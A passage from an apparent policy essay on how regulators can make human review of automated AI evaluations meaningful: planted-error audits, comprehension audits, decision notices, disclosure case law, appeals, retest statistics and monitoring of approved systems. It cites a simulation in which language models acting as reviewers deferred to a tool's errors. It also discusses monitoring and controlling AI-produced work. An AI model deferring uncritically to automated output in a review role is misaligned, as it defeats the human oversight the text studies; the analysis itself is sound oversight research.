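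The example also shows why an override rate alone is weak evidence of how well review works. These reviewers overturned 29 results in 1,000, or 2.9%. The same rate could have left as few as 21 errors, if all 29 overturned results had been wrong, or as many as 79, if all 29 had been correct.

Some European guidance warns that a decision may count as solely automated if people agree with the tool too often. Green objects that pushing people to disagree more will not help if they disagree when the tool is right. A quota for disagreement would be even worse, because staff could meet it by overturning a few results at random.

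### Getting reviewers to judge for themselves

One promising procedure is to have the reviewer record a provisional judgment before she sees the tool's result. Green, who is sceptical of most such measures, cites experiments in which this improved people's use of algorithmic advice. *A Human in the Loop Is Not a Human in Charge* reports a simulation of welfare decisions in which four language models played the reviewers. When they saw the recommendation first, the rate at which they corrected its errors in routine cases was 16.7 to 43.1 percentage points lower, depending on the model. The researchers offer this only as directional evidence, since language models aren't people. The result may be more directly useful to an agency that has one language model check another's work.

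A full provisional review of every file would use up the time the tool was meant to save. An agency could require one for a random tenth of files and record how often reviewers change their minds after seeing the tool's result. If they switch to the tool's answer as readily when it is wrong as when it is right, their review adds little. An official waiting for a test score can't guess it, but she can write down in advance what score would persuade her, for which configuration, and what other evidence she would still want.

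Reviewers also need the time and the power to disagree. Earlier research cited in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* suggests that complex tasks and time pressure may increase overreliance. A reviewer who must finish 30 files in an eight-hour day has 16 minutes for each. If checking the original documents takes an hour, she can do so for only a few files a day, whatever her formal powers. The agency should therefore base workloads on how long it takes to reject a result properly, which is usually much longer than it takes to accept one.

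Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. This may prevent careless overrides, but it also makes agreement the easy option. It would be fairer to require written reasons for agreeing as well as for overriding. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues, which found that people who felt accountable for their decisions verified more and showed less automation bias. These findings support accountability in general, but they are only indirect evidence for requiring written reasons.

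The form is worth having only if the reasons are specific to the file. The form could require a reviewer who agrees with the tool to name a document she checked and the strongest evidence against her conclusion. "I reviewed the result and concur" would fit every file, so it should not count. Reasons drafted by a language model shouldn't count either, because they would only give the official another automated result to check.

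Explanations from the tool itself are less helpful than many policies assume. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, cites a Stanford analysis that found explanations reduce overreliance mainly when checking them takes less effort than doing the task unaided and people have a reason to look closely. A page number that takes a reviewer straight to the relevant side-effect report is therefore probably more useful than three fluent paragraphs on why the drug seems safe.

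### Planting known errors

Planted errors, suggested earlier for comparing reviewers with and without AI tools, can also show how many errors reviewers catch in their ordinary work. Experts alter copies of real files by changing the tool's result or removing something important from its summary. Someone outside the review team keeps a list of the altered copies and removes them before any decision takes effect.

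Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors. The catch rate is 75%, and the Wilson interval used earlier for regrading runs from about 63% to 84%. In the example of 1,000 files, if reviewers still overturn 2% of correct results, review reduces the total number of errors when they catch more than 38% of the original ones, which is well below the bottom of the interval. At 75%, review would reduce the total from 50 errors to about 32.

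The average may hide a serious weakness. If 30 of the planted errors were invented studies and 30 were omitted side effects, the reviewers might have caught 28 of the invented studies (93%) but only 17 of the omitted side effects (57%). The agency could then give them a separate list of side effects from the trial database. Planted errors also don't show how often reviewers overturn correct results, so the agency still needs specialists to recheck a sample of the overrides.

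Planted errors may overstate how well reviewers do. They may be too easy to spot, like the invented answers for testing a grader. Adding 60 to a queue that naturally contains 50 also more than doubles the number of errors reviewers see, and reviewers who find errors often may stay more alert than usual. Spreading the 60 over a year would be better and would also show whether vigilance declines. Spatola reports from his own research that people who had come to rely on a tool's direct answers later missed even obvious errors. His article gives no figures, but he recommends testing whether users can still detect failures after repeated exposure, which a test during the first week of training would not show.

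There is little direct evidence that planting errors in files improves approval decisions. Doing so takes some staff time, but it lets the agency measure how often reviewers catch them, which it otherwise can't do. Reviewers who know that any file might be a test may also check more carefully while the tests continue. The agency should respond to poor results first by changing workloads and tools, because reviewers who fear punishment for missing an error may protect themselves by refusing everything doubtful.

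### Article 14 and comprehension audits

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias, interpret its results correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. These duties will not apply before December 2027, and many of the tools that regulators use to review product applications probably fall outside the Act's high-risk list. An agency can still use Article 14 as a checklist.

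It is a better checklist than most, because it mentions automation bias and the power to stop the system. But the studies of training and instructions show that people who know about a bias can still be swayed by it. A provider could supply a clear manual and a stop button, and the reviewers might still accept 80% of the errors. Bodkin and colleagues add that the Act is unclear about how much the people overseeing a system have to understand.

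They propose testing that understanding directly through comprehension audits, which they designed for AI companies, where staff increasingly approve code and experiments that AI systems produced. An independent auditor picks an important piece of work and questions the people responsible for it, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. The staff must answer without help from AI. They need a deep understanding of the design, how the implementation behaves and the process that produced it, and a good familiarity with the findings. They don't have to explain a model's internal workings better than the rest of the field can.

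If they fail, work stops on that contribution and any release that depends on it until they fix the problem, though they can appeal. After repeated failures, the company would suspend the unit's authority to release anything and withdraw releases already made. The auditors examine only a sample of the work, which keeps the cost down. Bodkin and colleagues present evidence that human review is declining in leading open-source AI projects, which supports the need for the audits but doesn't show that they work.

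The idea would transfer quite easily to approvals. Large agencies make only a few major decisions each year, too few to plant 60 errors for the signing official to catch. Instead, an examiner from outside her chain of command could question her for an hour before an approval takes effect. The approval should wait until she can say what the test measured, which configuration the evaluator tested, how often the grader was wrong, what evidence supported refusal and what result would have changed her mind.

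Bodkin and colleagues accept that understanding may be spread across a team, since no one person can answer for every part of a large AI project. An approval needs a stricter rule, because the law gives the decision to a particular official. She can leave the statistics to a specialist, but she should be able to explain why the specialist's answer was good enough to act on. A good explanation wouldn't prove that her decision was correct, since an articulate official can defend a mistake, but a poor one would be strong evidence that she had signed off on the test result without judging the case herself.

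## Giving reasons, disclosure and a right of appeal

An official who can explain her decision to an examiner can give most of the same explanation in writing to the people it affects. A refused applicant needs enough detail to find a mistake and prove it. A court needs the evidence the official had when she decided, including any evidence against her conclusion. The public mainly wants to know whether the regulator approves the right products, so it needs the reasons for approvals as well as refusals, and figures on how often each turned out to be wrong.

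### What a decision notice should contain

Suppose the law allows a medical chatbot on the market only if it fails on fewer than 5% of questions, and the agency uses the 400-trial test described earlier. A system passes with at most 11 failures, and this one had 17. The official could send the applicant a notice like this:

| Part of the notice | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Jane Smith, Director of Licensing, refused the application on 4 March under section 12 of the Act. |
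| Evaluation | An outside laboratory ran version 3.1 of the agency's test in February: 400 questions from 400 separate scenarios, with one attempt at each. |
| Configuration | Release 2.4 of the chatbot, with its drug database and safety filter. The audit file contains the hash. |
| Result | 17 failures, or 4.25%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 2.7% to 6.7%. |
| Marking | Version 6 of the automated grader flagged 19 answers. Two pharmacists reread them and confirmed 17 as failures. |
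| Weight | Decisive. The regulation forbids approval of a system with more than 11 failures. |
| Other evidence | The applicant's own test found 6 failures in 400, but hardly any of its questions concerned drug interactions. |
| What would have changed the result | Proof that at least six of the 17 answers were acceptable. |
| Appeal | The applicant has 28 days to ask for reconsideration, and can then go to the tribunal. The agency will supply the 17 answers and the pharmacists' comments on request. |

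An applicant that sees a result of 4.25% and a limit of 5% will probably think the agency has made a mistake. The official should therefore add a sentence explaining that the applicant has to show the true rate is below 5%, and that this result is consistent with a rate as high as 6.7%.

The line about six answers is probably the most useful to the applicant, because it shows what the company would have to prove on appeal. If the company's doctors can defend only three of the 17 answers, it can avoid the cost of an appeal and fix the chatbot instead.

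Nobody reread the 381 answers that the grader didn't flag. This doesn't harm the refused applicant, because any failures among them would only strengthen the case for refusal. But if the official had approved the chatbot, she should have had a sample of those answers reread and reported the result in the notice, because missed failures could harm patients.

The official should also write the reasons herself. Government Executive (2025) reported that at a July 2025 discussion of AI-drafted regulations, a former commissioner of the Commodity Futures Trading Commission asked how far reasoning drafted by AI would still be the agency's own decision. An applicant could ask the same about a refusal notice drafted by a language model. If the official does use a language model, she should disclose it. According to Public Citizen, an advocacy group, the Administrative Conference of the United States,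 a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, has suggested that openness about AI systems can make outside review easier.

### Hidden studies in two American cases

In December 1971 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limited the dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It justified the limit partly with tests at working plants, but manufacturers didn't get the details until the following April. An engineer consulted by one manufacturer then found fault with the sampling. The EPA had reported 0.202 pounds per ton in one test, but he put the correct figure at about 0.404, so a plant the EPA had cited to show that the limit was achievable might have exceeded it.

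In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), the D.C. Circuit called the late disclosure a critical defect and sent the rule back. The EPA had made matters worse by adding the engineer's analysis to the file without answering it. An agency only has to answer critics who show why an alleged mistake could have affected the result, and this engineer had done so.

The EPA's lawyers also told the court that the tests hadn't been the main basis for the limit. The judges wouldn't let them replace the reasons the agency had given at the time. The notice should include every reason the official relies on, because she may not be able to add one later.

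A later case, *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 2008), concerned the FCC's rules for sending internet traffic over power lines, which can interfere with nearby radios. The FCC had relied on five field studies by its own engineers, but the national association of amateur radio operators received them only after the rules were adopted, and with parts blacked out. The FCC argued that the missing passages were internal material on which it hadn't relied. The judges read the complete pages in private and found summaries of test data, scientific recommendations and conclusions about the methods. They ordered the FCC to publish the full studies and let people comment on them.

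According to ARRL, the association that had won the case, one of the full studies contained the conclusion that emissions had hardly weakened 230 metres from the device that fed the signal into the line. A radio engineer would have wanted to comment on that finding, though it doesn't prove that the rules were wrong.

If an agency fixes a test's tasks, grader and threshold by public rule, these two cases probably require it to publish the studies behind them, such as measurements of the grader's accuracy. The cases don't directly entitle a company to the file on its own refusal, because both concern the rulemaking provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act. For a single application, section 555(e) of the Act generally requires only prompt notice of a refusal and a brief statement of the grounds. Judge Tatel, who agreed with the result in the radio case, gave a further reason for disclosure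 that could also apply to single applications. He reasoned that judges have to review the whole record, and can't do so if the agency has removed the unfavourable parts.

Even the duty to publish studies behind a rule may not last. In a separate opinion in the same D.C. Circuit case, Judge Kavanaugh, who now sits on the Supreme Court, accepted the cement decision as binding but thought it inconsistent with the text of the Act. A legislature that wants applicants to see the evidence would do better to write that into the approval statute than to rely on these cases.

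### A score that nobody could check

Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated many of its teachers with software from a private company, SAS. The software gave each teacher an index by comparing the growth in their pupils' test scores with the Texas average and allowing for statistical uncertainty. Teachers with an index below −2 fell into the lowest category, so a teacher at −2.01 was rated lower than one at −1.99. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

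SAS treated the program as a trade secret. The district never checked the scores and conceded that teachers couldn't reproduce them. The teachers' expert couldn't either, despite having far more access to the code than a teacher would get. If someone did find an error, the district wouldn't promptly correct it, because it would have had to pay to reanalyze every teacher, which might have changed everyone else's score.

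In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Texas compared the teachers with two air traffic controllers who had lost their jobs over urine tests. The samples no longer existed by the time the controllers challenged the results, and an appeals court had ruled that the controllers should have had the chance to test the samples themselves. The Houston judge thought the teachers' argument was stronger in one respect, because a urine test is at least an established way of detecting something physical. But he didn't want to force SAS to reveal its program. He reasoned that if an agency can't use a secret algorithm fairly, the remedy is to overturn the agency's policy and let the algorithm stay secret.

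The judge only allowed the teachers' complaint about procedure to go to trial. He rejected their argument that the scores were irrational, because the Constitution lets governments use blunt tools. The trial never took place because the district settled that October, as Loewus (2017) reported in *Houston District Settles Lawsuit With Teachers' Union Over Value-Added Scores*.

The constitutional right also protects something a person already has, such as a teacher's contract. A company could probably rely on it if an agency tried to withdraw an approval, but a first-time applicant may not yet have anything for it to protect. Still, an agency could apply the judge's practical standard to every applicant and make sure that someone outside the vendor can recalculate the score. The audit file described earlier would usually be enough for that.

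### European rights to an explanation

A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment firm, had given her a poor automated rating. But the information the firm later sent her suggested that her credit was very good. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2025 (C-203/22) that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles the firm had actually applied to her data.

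The firm couldn't meet this requirement by sending her a complex formula, because she needed a concise explanation that she could understand. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), says it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result. The decision notice's line about six answers is an explanation of this kind.

An expert in the Austrian proceedings had wanted her to receive more, including the formula, the value assigned to each factor and a year's list of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check her own score. The Court required less. The European right mainly helps people understand a decision, but the Houston teachers wanted to verify one. A drug company with its own statisticians also needs to verify the result, so a plain summary would be a poor substitute for the raw outputs.

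Companies can't rely on the Austrian case, because the GDPR right it concerns, like the one in Article 22, belongs only to natural persons.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 86 AI Act Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, the decision must rest on the output of a system on the Act's high-risk list. It must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The list covers areas such as hiring, education and access to benefits. It doesn't normally include software that tests a drug, a reactor design or an AI model for a regulator, so a company refused approval would rarely have a claim. AlgoSoc points out that individuals have this right only where the GDPR doesn't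 already give them a right to an explanation.

It is also unclear in practice when Article 86 starts to apply. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, but that page predates the July 2026 amendment. The amendment postponed the rules for the listed high-risk systems to December 2027, so an organisation could argue that there are no high-risk decisions to explain until then. The European Commission's *Article 86*, which shows the Act as it stood on 27 July 2026, still includes the article.

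A company that deals with an EU institution has better protection in general administrative law. In 1991 the Court of Justice ruled on a case about a Japanese electron microscope that a Munich university had imported (C-269/90). The European Commission had refused to exempt the microscope from customs duty. It had followed the advice of a group of experts, as it always did, but the group lacked knowledge of the relevant sciences. The Court declared the refusal invalid. It reasoned that fair procedure matters even more when an authority has wide latitude on a technical question, so the authority must examine the case carefully, hear the applicant and give adequate reasons. An official who always follows an automated evaluation should likewise expect to be asked whether the evaluation was suited to the question she had to decide.

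### Trade secrets, dangerous answers and spoiled tests

The vendor of an automated grader may not want applicants to see how it works. The agency can use the purchase contract to require the vendor to let an applicant's expert rerun the grader on disputed answers under a confidentiality agreement. If the vendor won't agree, the agency can have people mark those answers instead. Marking 17 answers might take two pharmacists an afternoon, and the agency's refusal of approval would then no longer depend on a secret program.

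If the parties still disagree about what is secret, somebody independent should decide. In the Dun & Bradstreet case, the Court of Justice held that a firm claiming a trade secret must hand the material to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person requesting access may see. The Court also ruled out an Austrian law that generally excluded access wherever a trade secret was at stake. The agency has no reason to withhold the applicant's own secrets from the applicant and needs to remove them only from the public version.

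Security is a better reason for secrecy. Suppose an official refuses to approve an AI model because it gave correct instructions for one step in making a nerve agent. She can publish the type of danger, the number of attempts and how many succeeded, but not the instructions themselves. The applicant's employees with security clearance could read the full exchange. If the applicant has no such employees, it could choose a cleared representative.

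British courts use a version of this in national security cases, where lawyers called special advocates see secret evidence but generally can't discuss it with the person they represent. In 2009 the House of Lords ruled in *AF (No 3)* that people under control orders, which restricted the movements of terrorism suspects, must be told enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. A lawyer who can't talk to the company's engineers would struggle even more with a dispute about chemistry, so the cleared representative should be a chemist or bring one.

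Agencies also worry that a test will lose its value once applicants know the questions. They can publish the method, the number of questions on each topic, the grader's error rates and a few retired questions, while keeping the other questions secret. A refused applicant should also get the questions it failed. Suppose the agency has a bank of 4,000 questions and refuses 30 applicants a year, each of which failed 17 questions. Disclosure would use up at most 510 questions a year, or about 13% of the bank, and experts could write that many new ones in the same time. If the test ran on the applicant's own servers, the applicant may already have a copy of every question, in which case secrecy would protect very little.

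None of these objections justifies hiding the approval threshold or the name of the official.

### Reconsideration, retest, tribunal and court

A refused applicant should be able to start with the cheapest route that could correct the mistake.

| Route | Who decides | What it can correct | What it usually can't correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | A different official at the same agency | A wrong configuration, a miscount or badly marked answers | A mistake that the whole agency shares |
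| Independent retest | A second laboratory | Faulty equipment, a biased evaluator or an unlucky sample | An unsuitable test or threshold |
| Expert tribunal | Specialists, usually with a lawyer | A poor judgment about the evidence, including whether the test suits the product | A threshold fixed by a binding rule |
| Court | Judges | A lack of legal power, an unfair procedure or inadequate reasons | A reasonable scientific judgment that the applicant disputes |

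If the chatbot company can show that the pharmacists misjudged six answers, reconsideration should be enough. The second official should mark the disputed answers before seeing the first marks.

Many systems that are within the legal limit fail the 400-trial test through bad luck, and the natural remedy is a retest. But a retest also gives an unsafe system another chance to pass by luck, so the agency needs to set a rule in advance for combining the two results.

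A tribunal with technical members is the best place to argue that the test was the wrong one. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses Atomic Safety and Licensing Boards, which normally have one member with experience of legal proceedings and two with technical or other relevant expertise. Such a board could decide whether a question set about drug interactions resembles what patients ask. A judge would find that difficult, and a retest wouldn't address it. Specialists cost more. They may also share the assumptions of their field, so at least one should come from outside the industry that built the test.

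### How courts review a model

American judges are reluctant to overrule an agency on technical questions. When the FCC opened a band of radio frequencies to new unlicensed devices, existing users such as power companies feared harmful interference. The D.C. Circuit (2021) gave considerable deference to the FCC's conclusion that its rules would protect them, and rejected all their challenges except one raised by broadcasters.

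For automated evaluations, the most useful case on the limits of deference is *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. EPA* (1994), also from the D.C. Circuit. The EPA had used a general computer model of how pollutants spread through the air to help classify a chemical called MDI as high-risk. The model treated MDI as a gas, but MDI is a solid at ordinary temperatures and hardly evaporates. The judges accepted that a model need not fit every case perfectly, but they held the EPA's use of this one arbitrary because the model had no rational relationship to the known behaviour of the chemical.

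In the amateur radio case, the FCC estimated interference at a distance by assuming that a signal weakens by 40 decibels each time the distance grows tenfold, which leaves a hundredth of the field strength. The association submitted three British studies suggesting that 20 decibels might be more appropriate, which would leave a tenth. The FCC answered in one sentence that nobody had submitted convincing new information. The judges left the choice of figure to the FCC, but told it either to justify its figure with reasons that addressed the studies or to adopt another and explain why.

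An official can use an imperfect test if she explains why it suits the product. If an applicant for a children's medicine shows that the toxicity software was trained only on adult data, the official needs to answer that point specifically. Replying that the software is 95% accurate wouldn't be enough.

Jenner & Block's *Government Pressure on Regulators Could Prompt Premature AI Adoption* predicts that UK regulators under pressure to decide faster will turn to AI and face more court challenges. An applicant might argue that a decision was irrational because it relied on something the AI invented, that it was unfair because the regulator couldn't explain it, or that officials had fettered their discretion by relying too heavily on an algorithm. The firm also expects the courts to change how they handle expert evidence and the burden of proof. Joanna Ludlam, a partner at the firm, said that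 greater reliance on AI together with pressure for speed was "bound to increase the risk" of unlawful decisions, according to its *Partner Joanna Ludlam Discusses UK Government Regulatory Processes*. The firm advises on litigation, so it has some interest in predicting more of it, but the grounds it lists are well established.

An English case from 2008, *Eisai v NICE*, suggests that fairness can require an agency to hand over working software. NICE, which advises the health service on which medicines are worth their cost, had assessed a drug for Alzheimer's disease with a spreadsheet model. It gave the manufacturer a version it could read but not run. The Court of Appeal held that this was unfair because the company needed to change the assumptions and see how the result changed. A refused applicant could make a similar argument about an automated grader.

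### Robodebt and the burden of proof

A formal right of appeal can fail if the person appealing has to prove the software's result wrong. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, software compared the income that welfare recipients had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When the two didn't match, the department asked recipients to explain the difference, often years later. If they couldn't produce old payslips or bank statements, the software calculated a debt by spreading their annual income evenly over the year, much as Michigan's agency did with quarterly wages.

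The department was legally required to show that a debt existed, but it treated an average as proof and left people to find the evidence against it. Many who had done nothing wrong no longer had their payslips, and some simply paid. The government claimed more than A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people on this unlawful basis and collected about A$751 million of it.

Some people did appeal and win. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The department neither appealed against such decisions nor changed the scheme. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't learn from them. The averaging continued until November 2019, when the government conceded Deanna Amato's Federal Court case.

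Approval regulation rightly puts some of the burden of proof on the applicant, so the chatbot company should have to prove that its chatbot is safe. But when only the agency has the chatbot's answer and the grader, the company shouldn't have to prove that the grader misread the answer. The agency should have to show that its test ran correctly. If it can't produce the outputs, it should disregard the old result and pay for a new test.

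In Robodebt, a successful appeal corrected one debt but left the faulty rule in place. When an appeal exposes a flaw in an automated evaluation, the agency should reopen every decision the flaw could have affected, even if the applicant never appealed. It should also publish the appeal ruling, with personal details and trade secrets removed.

### People harmed by a false approval

Appeals mostly correct false refusals, because the companies that appeal are the ones that were refused. Someone who will be injured next year by a wrongly approved product doesn't know that she is affected, so even a perfect appeal system for applicants would miss the five unsafe approvals in the earlier example of 1,000 applications.

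Even people who object in time may not be able to challenge an approval in court. An American court will hear a challenge only from someone with standing, which requires an actual or imminent injury that the decision caused and that the court could remedy. In *FDA v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024), doctors who opposed abortion challenged the FDA's decisions to relax its restrictions on the abortion drug mifepristone. The Supreme Court unanimously held that they lacked standing because they neither prescribed nor used the drug and hadn't shown that the FDA's decisions would injure them, so it did not consider whether the FDA had weighed the evidence properly. In England a challenger needs only a "sufficient interest", and judges often accept that campaign groups have one. But a group still has to find out about the approval before the time limit, which is normally three months at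 most.

Outsiders can take part more easily in nuclear licensing. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission generally presumes that anyone living within about 50 miles of a proposed power reactor has standing to join the licensing proceedings. This works because a reactor has a fixed site. The people an AI model could harm may live anywhere, so a legislature would have to define their rights differently, perhaps by letting a public advocate or a recognised patients' or consumers' group bring a case for them.

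Competitors and determined opponents could use wider standing to delay good products. An agency could limit this by asking challengers to identify a specific flaw in the evaluation, much as the cement manufacturers had to show why a sampling error mattered, and by leaving the approval in force during the challenge unless the possible harm is grave.

Giving people notice is cheaper and needs no change to the law on standing. The agency could publish a decision notice for every approval, with the configuration, the result and the evidence against approval, and let anyone ask for reconsideration. The FDA already accepts "citizen petitions", in which any member of the public can ask it to take or reverse an action. A patient harmed by an approved chatbot's advice to take a dangerous dose could check the notice to see whether the test had covered drug interactions, and send the agency the chatbot's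 answer.

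## Renewing, changing and withdrawing an approval

An approved chatbot may change a dozen times before a patient complains about its advice, but the test behind the approval covered only one configuration. A new model, filter or drug database can alter answers unrelated to the reason for the update. deVadoss would therefore require a new assessment after every change to the configuration. Taken literally, this would mean 400 new trials after someone corrected a spelling mistake in the chatbot's instructions, and companies might leave small faults unfixed as a result. A regulator could instead require companies to report every change, with a new hash, and then decide how much testing each change needs.

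### Which changes need a new test

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from the Brussels research centre CERRE, sorts changes into four layers. The table gives a reasonable response for each.

| What changed | Example | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Retraining on new data | Repeat the full test |
| The rest of the system | A new search tool or revised instructions | Repeat the full test if the system can now do something new; otherwise compare the old and new versions |
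| The safeguards | A looser filter | Repeat the safety questions and let skilled testers attack the system |
| The organisation | Fewer staff checking the answers | Plant errors again and count how many the staff catch |

Some important changes involve no new code. In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer's staff use a settings menu to lower the cut-off score for shortlisting job applicants. A hash of the model's weights would not reveal this, so the configuration record has to include the settings.

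To check a small change, an evaluator can give the old and new versions the same 400 questions and look only at those where one succeeds and the other fails. Suppose the old version fails 3 questions and the new one fails 11, which is still few enough to pass. Suppose also that the new version corrects 1 of the old failures and adds 9 new ones. If the two versions were equally good, a result at least this unfavorable to the new one would occur only about 1% of the time, so the update has probably made the chatbot worse. The comparison works only if the company hasn't trained the new version on those questions.

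Comparing each version only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Ten updates that each add 0.3 percentage points would raise a failure rate from 2% to 5%, but each update would add only about one failure in 400 trials. The evaluator should therefore also compare each version with the one the agency originally approved. CERRE suggests checking periodically whether a series of small updates has added up to a large one, although it would weigh this against the burden on companies. It also warns that very strict rules could discourage companies from improving their systems. The warning is reasonable, although the companies that gave support or input to CERRE's series included Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which would benefit from looser rules.

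A change to one supplier's product can also cause harm through another's. CERRE describes a hospital where one system estimates each patient's surgical risk, a second uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses, and a third uses it to set alarms on the ward. The first supplier releases an update that makes the estimates more accurate for elderly patients. But the third supplier tuned its alarms to the old estimates, so they may now miss a patient who is getting worse. An approval could require suppliers to warn customers whose systems depend on their results before releasing an update that changes those results.

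### Approving changes in advance

A company that knows how it will update a product can ask for approval of the updates at the start. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the maker of a medical device that contains AI can submit a plan that lists the changes it intends to make, describes how it will develop and test them, and assesses their effects. The agency reviews the plan together with the device, and the company then doesn't need a new submission for each change in the plan.

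Suppose a device looks for skin cancer in photographs. Its maker could plan to retrain the software every three months on new photographs from the same type of camera, and to release each version only if it finds at least 92% of the cancers in a fresh set of images. The plan would not cover support for a different type of camera. King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, a law firm's summary of an earlier FDA draft covering all devices, quotes the agency's advice to include "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". FDA slides on that draft also call for defining acceptance criteria in advance, which would stop the company from lowering the 92% threshold after a disappointing result.

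The EU's AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system, meaning a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. *Recital 128* gives a change of operating system or software architecture as an example. Changes that the company planned and assessed at the outset don't count, and *Article 43* confirms this for systems that continue to learn in use. According to CERRE, the EU's general guide to product rules says that companies needn't repeat tests on anything the change doesn't affect. That rule is harder to apply to a retrained model than to a machine with a new motor, because retraining can affect any of the model's answers.

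The two schemes differ most in who examines the plan. In the United States, FDA reviewers read it before the device goes on sale. Under Article 43, the makers of most systems on the high-risk list assess their own systems, so a company that sells hiring software decides which future changes its assessment covers and has an incentive to describe them broadly. A national authority can object later, but by then the updated software may have rejected thousands of applicants.

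The Act is clearer about changes made by customers, who become legally responsible for a high-risk system if they substantially modify it. The July 2026 amendment, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, requires the original maker to give such a customer technical documents, a list of known limitations and ways the system fails, and access for testing. The amendment did not change the definition of a substantial modification. The Commission must publish guidelines on applying that definition, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 96*, but CERRE still described them as forthcoming in June 2026.

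Neither approach prevents a company from retraining its software until a lucky version passes, so a plan should also limit the number of attempts.

### The cost of free retests

Suppose a test wrongly passes a bad system 5% of the time, and the company that makes the system can retake the test freely. The chance of failing ten times in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so the system has about a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, even if the company improves nothing.

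deVadoss simulated a system that enters the market 24 times, with a new 400-trial test each time. At each entry there is a 70% chance that the system is good and fails only 2% of the time. Otherwise it is exactly at the 5% limit, and the regulator should refuse it. He compared three ways to ration the risk of a false pass:

- Fixed reset allows a 5% risk at every entry, as if the earlier tests had never happened.
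- Halving allows a 2.5% risk at the first entry, 1.25% at the second and so on, so the total never exceeds 5%.
- Alpha-investing gives the company an allowance of risk, which shrinks after a failed test and grows after a pass.

| Rule | Chance of at least one false pass | False passes as a share of all passes | Good systems that pass | Error that the rule limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reset | 23% | 1.6% | 94% | A false pass in any single test |
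| Halving | 1.0% | 0.3% | 21% | Any false pass in the whole series |
| Alpha-investing | 34% | 2.7% | 92% | The share of passes that are false |

The shares of false passes come from an adjusted formula that makes them look slightly smaller than they are.

Halving prevents nearly all false passes, but it also causes many good systems to fail. The maximum number of failures allowed falls from 11 at the first entry to 7 at the fifth and 4 at the tenth. A good system averages 8 failures, so its chance of passing falls from 89% to about 45% and then to about 10%. That may be acceptable for a product that could kill many people, but it is hard to justify for a low-risk product such as an invoice sorter.

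Alpha-investing did slightly worse than fixed reset on all three measures in this simulation, but it protects better against a worse mix of systems. If the system were at the limit all 24 times, the chance of at least one false pass would be about 58% under fixed reset and at most 5% under alpha-investing. Systems far above the limit add much less risk of a false pass. When the bad systems failed 8% of the time, fewer than one series in 1,000 included a false pass under any of the rules.

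A company could also try to restart the count by splitting one product into several. deVadoss suggests giving each company one risk budget to divide among its products, but the regulator then has to know which products belong to which company.

All this conflicts with an applicant's right to a retest. A separate second test would raise the chance of passing from 46% to about 71% for a system that fails 3% of the time, which is within the legal limit. It would also double the chance of passing for a system at the limit, from 1.9% to 3.8%.

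Combining the results of the two tests works better. The agency could announce in advance that a system passes with at most 10 failures in the first 400 trials or, if it needs a retest, at most 27 in all 800. The system that fails 3% of trials would then have about a 78% chance of passing, and the one at the limit about a 2.3% chance. In exchange, applicants would be allowed one fewer failure in the first round.

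If the laboratory tested the wrong version by mistake, the agency should discard the result and not count it against the applicant. Someone who hasn't seen the score should decide whether there was a mistake, since an applicant that passed would have no reason to report one.

### Monitoring, suspension and replacement

A regulator should review an approval if the version in use differs from the approved one, the failure rate rises, someone reports serious harm, or the original test turns out to be faulty. Problems with the evaluator can also justify a review. When an EU authority changes a notified body's designation, it has to assess the effect on the body's certificates and can require the body to suspend or withdraw them, according to the text published by the Future of Life Institute. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 36* states that when a notified body closes, its certificates can remain valid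 for nine months if another body takes responsibility for the systems in writing and fully reassesses them in that time.

Monitoring detects large problems much sooner than small ones. In another of deVadoss's simulations, a system handled 2,000 tasks, with a failure rate that started at 2% and rose halfway through. When the rate rose to 20%, the monitor always raised an alarm, on average 55 tasks after the rise. When it rose to 8%, still well above the limit, the monitor raised an alarm only 45% of the time, on average 490 tasks after the rise. These figures assume that the regulator learns of each failure at once, but a patient who takes a wrong dose may not become ill for weeks.

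Someone also needs the power to act on an alarm. Under the European Commission's *Article 44*, a notified body that finds a system no longer meets the requirements must suspend, restrict or withdraw the system's certificate, unless the company fixes the problem by a deadline. The body must give reasons, and the company can appeal. A notified body may therefore have to suspend the certificate of a customer that pays its fees. A public agency could let a duty officer suspend an approval for 14 days and have the accountable official decide whether to extend the suspension.

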